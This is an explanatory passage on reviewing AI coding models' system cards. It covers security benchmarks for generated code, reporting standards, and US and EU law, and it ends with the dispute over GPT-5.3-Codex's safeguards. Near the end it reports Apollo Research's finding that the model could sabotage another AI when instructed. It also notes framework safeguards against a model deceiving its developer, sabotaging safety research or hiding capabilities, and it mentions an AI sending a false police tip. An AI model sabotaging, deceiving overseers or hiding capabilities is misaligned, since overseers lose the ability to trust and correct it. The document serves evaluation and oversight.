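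Instructions changed how much the agents copied from neighbouring code. When told to follow the project's existing style, as many companies tell their agents to do, GLM 5.3 lost 9 points instead of 4.5 when the neighbouring code was vulnerable. A warning not to copy bugs removed the loss for Claude Opus 5 but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that a separate review step could catch many mistakes. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure measures recall but not precision.

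A system card's test in a tidy project may therefore overstate how secure the model's code will be in an old, neglected one. A company with 20 years of neglected code should expect worse results than a start-up writing its code from scratch.

### Three objections to the tests

Developers can fairly object that these tests select risky tasks. Every LSCBench scenario contains a known vulnerability, and for the public ones the researchers favoured larger projects with more complicated repairs. A team's work also includes tasks that rarely create security problems, such as changing the colour of a button. Suppose that 50 of a team's 1,000 tasks resemble those in LSCBench. At Fable 5's rate of 66%, about 33 of those 50 would produce working but vulnerable code. The claim that most AI-written code is vulnerable would be wrong for that team, though 33 vulnerabilities could still be serious.

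The tests may also overstate how secure the code is, because they check mainly for the flaw that was there before, and code that avoids it may contain another. They also don't show that agents are worse than people. The tasks come from places where human programmers had made the same mistake, and neither SusVibes nor LSCBench tested people on them under the same conditions.

Some agents may have memorised the public projects, including their flaws. The experts who examined failed LSCBench attempts found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original code. Memorisation probably doesn't explain all the failures, because the agents succeeded on only 17.8% of the Java tasks, which came from the companies' own software. But the Java tasks also included more of the difficult types of flaw, so these results don't show how much memorisation contributed.

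A second objection is that the prompts don't mention security, whereas a professional would ask for it. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompts asking for secure code.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
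| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The objection is therefore partly right. Adding one sentence nearly doubled Sol's score with almost no downside, and a developer could put it in the product's standing instructions so users don't have to remember it. But more than half of Sol's attempts still failed, and data exposure hardly improved.

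SusVibes found a similar result for older models. Its standard prompt already included a general reminder about security, and telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its score only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking it to identify the likely weaknesses first raised the score to 14.5% but lowered the share of working code from 57.0% to 50.0%.

The third objection is that people review code before using it. These tests don't measure what happens after the agent hands over its work, so their results are not rates of flaws in finished products. A bank with a security team and its own scanners may catch most of the flaws. The tennis club volunteer has neither and will probably publish the page once the login works. Sun and colleagues also argue that agents now produce more code than people can review. A developer that relies on human review to control this risk should say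 so in the card and tell users what to look for.

### What a sufficient card would report

The review by Patir and colleagues recommends reporting three rates together: working code, working and secure code, and the secure share of working code. The last rate can mislead on its own. In one of the review's experiments, telling GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and improve its code before submitting it raised the secure share of working code from 71.3% to 95.8%. But the share of code that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%, and the share that was both working and secure fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.1%, so some of the apparent gain came from insecure programs that no longer worked.

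They also recommend judging the whole project, because a protection may be in a different file from the one the agent was asked to write. Their fourth measure is whether the code uses the expected defence. In their data, code resisted an attack without that defence in 1,100 cases, and used it but remained vulnerable in 287. This measure is useful for research but less important in a card, because a buyer mainly needs to know whether the attack works.

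The other studies suggest also reporting results by type of flaw, with and without a security reminder, and in a project that already has flaws. Jiang and colleagues argue for running each task several times, since a customer usually runs an agent once and needs to know how much the outcome varies. The developer should also confirm that its security tests fail on known vulnerable code and pass on the repaired version.

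Public results for GPT-5.6 Sol already fill most of such an entry.

| What to report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Product and settings | Codex 0.154.0, maximum reasoning effort, no internet access |
| Working code | 401 of 450 tasks (89.1%) |
| Working and secure code | 111 of 450 tasks (24.7%) |
| Secure share of working code | 111 of 401 (27.7%) |
| With a security reminder | 46.2% working and secure |
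| Best and worst types of flaw | Memory safety (31%) and data exposure (0%) |
| Effect of existing flaws | 91% secure beside secure code and 42% beside vulnerable code, in the separate test by Sun and colleagues |
| Variation between runs | Not measured on LSCBench, which allowed one attempt per task |

An entry like this takes less than a page and reveals no attack methods. A developer with private tests could fill in the same rows, and if the rows are missing, a reviewer can send the developer the table as a list of questions.

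## Score the document against published reporting standards

Reviewers can take some of their questions from the several sets of criteria that researchers and government institutes have published since 2023 for what AI developers should disclose. Some include a scoring system. None is specific to coding models. The most detailed one covers only chemical and biological tests, but most of its questions apply equally well to a hacking test.

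### STREAM's criteria and grades

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would confirm or exclude it, and a sample question |
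| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards running, and the prompts, tools and limits used |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
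| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, the questions about human graders don't apply to a test that a model grades. A test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet 23.

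Each criterion has a minimum and a requirement for full credit. For example, the minimum for the number of questions is to state how many the model answered. If those questions came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of that test and how the developer chose the questions. On each criterion, a report earns 1 point for full credit, 0.5 for the minimum and 0 for anything less. Half points are meant to recognise honest effort, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

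The information also has to be in the report itself. If a test's creators published human scores in their own paper, a developer gets no credit for those scores unless its report repeats them. This rule would count against OpenAI's short addenda, which rely on earlier cards. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

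The last category covers information that outsiders can rarely find, such as how long the safety team had to review the results before release. In a fictional sample answer, three of the eight safety team members dispute the risk rating, and the developer explains who reviewed their objections and what it changed in response. A real account like that would help a reviewer judge the decision as well as the test.

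STREAM's grades measure only reporting quality. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and receive full marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also isn't sufficient for red-teaming or for experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues expected extending it to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward, but as of December 2026 no cybersecurity version seems to exist.

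### How three real reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all three came out before the standard did.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each company could therefore have improved its report considerably by adopting the others' reporting practices. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving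 a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

A missing detail can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that required choosing one answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

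Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. That result is more worrying than a modest gain over the previous Gemini, though it needs a caveat because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Hacking results that a developer compares only with those of its own earlier models likewise don't show how the model compares with human experts.

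The study covers three reports from one season, and its three authors had helped write STREAM. To keep the grading fair, two of them graded most of the tests independently, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They still found that the grading required judgement. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so their figures are a poor guide to cards published in late 2026.

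### Reading the CVE-Bench entry with STREAM's questions

McCaslin and colleagues did not write STREAM for hacking tests, so a STREAM score for one would have no authority. STREAM's general questions still help in reading an entry. The table applies some of them to CVE-Bench, the web application hacking test on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%.

| Question | What OpenAI reports | What is missing from the text |
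|---|---|---|
| What danger does the test concern? | Consistency, one of three skills that OpenAI associates with severe attacks | Little, since OpenAI also explains that web applications are only part of the risk |
| Which score would change the conclusion? | Falling short on any of the three hacking tests rules out High | The pass mark |
| What does a task look like? | The kinds of software attacked, such as online shops and mail servers | A sample task, and what counts as a successful exploit |
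| How many tasks did the model attempt? | 34 of 40, because of technical problems with the rest | Which six OpenAI left out, and whether they were harder |
| Which version did OpenAI test? | The model's name | Whether it was the released version, and which safeguards were running |
| How did OpenAI elicit the model's best performance? | A general description of the task, with no source code and no description of the flaw | The tools provided and any limit on time or computing |
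| How certain is the score? | Single attempts, averaged over three runs | A margin of error |
| How would people do? | OpenAI's experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward | A human baseline, or a reason for not having one |

Some of these gaps are minor. CVE-Bench is public, so a reader can look up a sample task and the rules for success, although under STREAM the developer would get no credit for that.

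The margin of error matters more, and a reader can estimate it. If all 102 attempts (34 tasks, three runs each) were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 83% to 94%. If the three runs of each task always had the same outcome, there would be only 34 independent results, and the interval would be about 76% to 96%. Both intervals include GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 87%.

The missing pass mark and human baseline are harder to excuse, because OpenAI supplies both in the same card for TroubleshootingBench, a biology test in which the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs take the test and uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Readers can therefore compare the model with experts and see which score would cause concern. OpenAI could do the same for CVE-Bench by giving professional security testers the same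 applications and a time limit. That might be expensive, but STREAM allows a developer to explain the cost and offer another comparison instead.

A reviewer of a hacking test also needs to ask questions not in STREAM, such as whether anyone was defending the target and how the developer kept the model from attacking systems outside the test.

### Scoring companies and whole documents

Other projects score a wider range of disclosures in less depth. The best known is the annual index described in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which has rated major AI developers on 100 indicators since 2023. It covers much more than safety testing, including the data, labour and computing power behind a model. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers scored ten companies for the first edition using public information, let them contest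 the scores, then published the results. For the second edition, 14 companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed information for the first time.

Companies' average disclosure score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. But the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two averages therefore don't show how much less companies disclosed. Meta and Mistral lost 29 and 37 points, well over the average drop of 18, so stricter criteria probably explain only part of their decline. Scoring their 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators would show how much.

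No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared. A buyer can use the index to see which companies tend to be open, but a company's high score is weak evidence that the safety section for its latest coding model is sufficient.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses software to score the documentation for individual models. The software searches the web for material on each topic, then three language models label the material as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. Because the software gathers evidence from many pages, a developer can score well even if its safety case is scattered across them, though it would lose credit for this under STREAM.

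The Atlas distributes its 100 points in a way that suits coding models poorly. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points and critical risks 20, but of those 45 points, only 5 are for hacking risk, 4 for jailbreaks, and 1 each for refusals and red-team results. None of the 36 topics in the scoring table is the security of the code a model writes.

Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They wrote in a chart caption that coverage of safety-critical categories was often below 50%, but they reported higher figures for most of these categories in the text. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness. Only interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, was clearly below half, at about 20%. The more serious problem was that many cards mentioned safety without describing any tests in detail. Chae and colleagues made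 the same complaint about open-weight models.

The cards were also hard to search because they used 947 different section names between them, including 97 for information on how to use the model. A reviewer who finds no section called "Cybersecurity" should try several other terms before deciding that the developer left the subject out.

### Records of individual tests

A test result also depends on the conditions the testers worked under. Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed Audit Cards to record these conditions. According to McCaslin and colleagues' summary, an Audit Card would cover limits on resources, such as computing power and data access, and independent checks, such as peer review. This information is useful for judging the outside tests that developers cite in system cards, such as searches for jailbreaks.

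*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database instead of another form for developers to fill in. The database draws about 102,000 results from existing collections, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It has no pass mark. For each result, readers can see whether the settings needed to reproduce it are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with others.

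The database also links each score to the exact part of the test that produced it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced portion of a version called MATH-500. Similarly, "90% on CVE-Bench" should read "90% of single attempts on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, with no description of the flaw". A reviewer can rewrite any headline score this way and request any missing details.

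Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in the published record:

- For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

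The last figure is a good reason to look for an outside result before relying on a developer's own. The organisations may have used different settings, and few models have been through the same test twice, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers' scores are wrong. The figure for documentation may also be low because software collected much of the information and could have missed some.

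The website for the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* treats an empty field as "a claim not made" rather than an error. That approach makes sense for system cards too. OpenAI's 90% score has no margin of error, which doesn't make it false but leaves its precision unknown.

### Guidance from government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document advises outside testers but has no scoring system. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring before they begin, record the model version and whether safeguards were on, keep full logs, and report uncertainty. It also recommends that they compare automated grades with human ones on a sample and disclose any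 signs that the model identified the situation as a possible test.

Testers often try several prompts to get a model's best performance. If they choose the prompt and calculate the final score using the same questions, the score will be too high, because the winning prompt was partly lucky on those questions. Readers can't detect this mistake from the score. The network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result. A developer could confirm in one sentence that it kept the two sets apart.

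The guidance leaves out much of what a coding model's safety section contains, including tests of agents, red-teaming, automated refusal tests and the interpretation of results. The network notes, however, that many of the recommended practices also suit agents. A card could follow every recommendation and still leave a reader unable to judge how the developer tested its monitor.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes a broader standard with five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest.

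Disclosing conflicts of interest is a useful addition to system cards. Readers already know that a developer has an interest in its own results, but they may not know who paid an outside tester or whether the developer could stop the tester from publishing. A safety section should include both facts for each outside test it cites.

The US standards agency NIST has addressed some of the same topics. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a second NIST publication, which addresses common ways of reporting results that can misstate their uncertainty. According to UK AISI's summary of advice from the French institute INESIA, testers with limited resources should first establish what decision their work will inform and what results would change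 it. A developer could use the same rule to decide which tests should get the most space in a card.

### Where scoring can mislead

These scores measure how much a developer reports about a test, so a poor test described in detail can score well. Suppose a company publishes a sample task, a human baseline and a margin of error for a hacking test that every recent model passes. It would score higher than a company that describes a much better test in two lines. A reviewer therefore has to judge the quality of the test separately.

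A total score can also hide the one omission that matters. STREAM gives one point each for a sample question and for the scores that would indicate danger, but a release decision is much more likely to depend on the second. Weighting the criteria differently doesn't remove the problem, as the five points for hacking in the Atlas show. It is safer to start with the claim behind the developer's decision, such as "this model is below High", and check the criteria relevant to it before adding up the points.

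Developers can also write a document just to score well. ISED warns that overly rigid templates may encourage gaming. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, makes a similar point about TEVV-Athlon, a draft NIST framework for testing AI systems that deliberately has no standard list of tests. Marks argues that organisations that turn it into a checklist would illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people target it.

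Scoring will probably make documents longer, because a developer can raise its score by adding a page for every criterion. Readers of a 300-page card may then miss the paragraph that affects them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the length by offering a three-page template and choosing criteria that a developer can often meet in a few sentences. A developer could put the completed template at the front of the chapter and move the supporting detail to an appendix.

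More disclosure can also help attackers. ISED advises testers to withhold dangerous test questions and successful jailbreak methods from the public, and to decide separately what to share with trusted bodies and the model's developer. Testers can still publish how they built and checked a dataset, perhaps with an invented example. STREAM's statements from independent bodies also give readers evidence without revealing dangerous details, but their value depends on how much the body could see. "A government institute reviewed our tests" could mean that its staff read the full logs or only saw a slide presentation, so the statement should specify what they examined and whether they agreed with the conclusion.

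However, security rarely justifies withholding a pass mark. Readers need it to check the developer's decision, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model needed 85% to pass.

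## Compare the document with the law and the developer's own framework

The standards in the previous section are voluntary, but California already requires the largest developers to publish some of what a system card contains and to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois will soon do the same. A reviewer can therefore also check a card against the statute and the developer's framework.

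### Which developers and models the state laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same date. The three laws share much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models offer those models nationwide, including in these three states.

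All three laws apply to a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, shows that this total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that affect a safety section apply to these developers.

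A strong coding model can stay below the laws' computing-power threshold if its developer trains it efficiently. The laws don't require the developer to publish how much computing power it used, so a reader often can't tell whether the laws cover a particular model unless the card says so.

The RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A company whose code editor only connects programmers to other companies' models has no duties under the act, even if the editor's own instructions and permissions cause harm.

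### What developers must publish and what only officials see

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registering with the state, and a year later for the framework and audits |
| Published by large developers | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
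| Sent to officials in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and incident reports | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The transparency report is the legal requirement that most resembles a system card, and all three laws let a developer publish it inside one. In the report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

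California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as thresholds and safeguards, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims more easily. Its clause on transparency reports has no starting date of its own, so a cautious developer would plan for January 2027.

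Officials receive information that readers of the card don't. Every three months by default, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

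Few of the accidents that coding agents have caused would count as critical incidents. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test for such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a police department probably doesn't fit any of these categories, so Anthropic's report on it appears to go beyond what the laws require. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported.

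### A worked example: the GPT-5.3-Codex card and California's list

The table applies California's list to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It assumes that the model is above the computing threshold.

| Item in the law | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Release date | A publication date of 5 February 2026 |
| Languages and types of output | No list |
| Intended uses | Long-running programming tasks, and not general conversation |
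| Restrictions | A ban on malicious hacking and on unauthorised security work |
| Risk assessments and results | Biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular, Apollo Research, and the US and UK government institutes |
| Other steps under the framework | An internal Safeguards Report, and a finding by the Safety Advisory Group |

The missing list matters little because it has little to do with safety and OpenAI may publish that information on another page. On the more important items, the card contains far more than a summary. A developer could have met the same requirements in a few pages, without reporting a monitor's error rates or a count of jailbreaks, so legal compliance is a poor test of whether a safety section is sufficient.

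The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. An honest mistake, such as OpenAI's sentence about which earlier model solved Leaked Token, would almost certainly be exempt.

### How far the laws reach hacking and insecure code

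All three states define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

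That last condition excludes much of the misuse that system cards discuss. If a gang with no hacker tells a model to rob a bank and leaves it to work alone, the attack could qualify, provided the loss is large enough. But if a skilled hacker directs the same model step by step, a person is arguably supervising it, so the attack may fall outside the definition even if the loss is the same. A campaign against hundreds of small firms may also fall outside it, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

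Developers' frameworks often go further than the statutes. OpenAI's High level covers hacking on a larger scale, with or without human supervision. It is less clear whether a state could penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise about an attack too small to be catastrophic, because the statutes define a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risk.

The definition doesn't cover ordinary insecure code, such as a tennis club's membership page that leaks passwords, because a model that writes such code is neither attacking anyone nor escaping control. A developer could comply with all three laws without publishing anything about the security of the code its model writes, so a buyer who needs that information has to ask for it or look for outside tests.

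### The EU's Model Report

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the safety chapter's drafters said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

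Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the report describes how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. It covers some of the same subjects as a system card but goes first to a regulator, and the public card may not contain everything the AI Office received.

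The Code covers hacking more directly than the state laws do, because it names cyber offence as a systemic risk. It also sets shorter reporting deadlines for some incidents, which BCLP gives as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the safety chapter covers models, not the products built on them, and a club website that leaks data is far too small a problem to count as a systemic risk.

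The Code is also stricter than California law about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess each model. They are exempt if the model is comparable to others already shown to be safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In California, a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so.

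The rules applied from 2 August 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported at the time that the AI Office could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models released before the rules applied. A reviewer of an older coding model should therefore check its release date before treating a missing report as a breach.

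### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about a month after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. Fortune covered the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The framework requires safeguards to prevent a model with High hacking ability from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High without putting these safeguards in place. It did not dispute that OpenAI had launched the model with protections against misuse, such as the Safety Reasoner and trusted access.

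OpenAI had written in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that High hacking ability alone triggers these safeguards for any internal use of a model. It said it meant that the safeguards are needed when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

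Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

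OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule alongside the release that depended on it, and that timing counts against the company. A company may well discover that it drafted a rule badly, but a correction a month earlier would have been more convincing because readers could have seen that OpenAI settled the rule before it needed the exception.

OpenAI also had thin evidence on autonomy. It admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the programming test TerminalBench. Other results in the card were mixed. The model failed every scenario in Irregular's test of long attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But in the chapter on hacking, OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through multi-step operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found the model still making progress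 after tens of hours.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it wrote that it did not yet have evidence of the necessary ability, and it did not apply the extra safeguards. To be equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed either a test good enough to rule out that ability or the safeguards.

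Apollo Research's results make this caution more relevant. When Apollo told the models to sabotage another AI model, GPT-5.3-Codex's best of ten attempts scored 0.88 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm. However, the tasks were short, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. The results therefore show that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out sabotage when instructed, but not that it was inclined to sabotage or could avoid detection.

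OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal Safeguards Report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the card is strong evidence that OpenAI lacked a required safeguard.

| Question | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Which level did OpenAI assign? | High for hacking, as a precaution |
| Did that level require protections against misuse? | Yes, and OpenAI launched with them |
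| Did it require protections against the model itself in internal use? | Not without long-range autonomy, according to OpenAI; yes, according to the Midas Project |
| What was the evidence on autonomy? | Substitute tests and expert judgement |
| What protection did OpenAI have? | Monitoring after the fact |

A table like this would be useful in any card because the writer has to state whether each promise in the framework applies, and the reader can see which answers depend on interpretation.

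The dispute involves an unclear part of SB 53. The law's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements could protect OpenAI's public statements that it had complied. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity. Only the state's Attorney General can seek that penalty, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

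OpenAI promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in later versions. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A reviewer should compare a card with the version in force when the model was released, because a later version may have resolved the ambiguity in the developer's favour.

### Frameworks that are too vague to break

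Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is harder to penalise than one that promises to stop at a certain test score.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used vague words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most also reserved discretion over major steps, with phrases such as "may consider"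 and "as appropriate".

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. They also rated written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so developers can't dismiss all of the missing commitments as impractical.

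The largest gap was in governance, where the median company scored 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. These ratings date from December 2025, so a reviewer should check for a newer version of the framework before relying on a company's score.

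Because of this vagueness, "we followed our framework" can mean very different things. A reviewer should find the exact promise behind the claim and ask what the developer would have had to do to break it. If no realistic action would have broken the promise, keeping it is weak evidence of safety.

### How outsiders can verify a developer's account

Readers can use public documents to recount a table or compare a developer's results with an outside tester's, but not to tell whether the developer left out a bad result. Employees can sometimes show this, and SB 53 protects those who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they can also sue over retaliation. Customers have fewer options, because the New York and Illinois laws expressly give private parties no right to sue over violations.

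Another approach is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

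In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated this acceleration. An outsider with only the August report, and no internal data, could not have made that correction with the same confidence.

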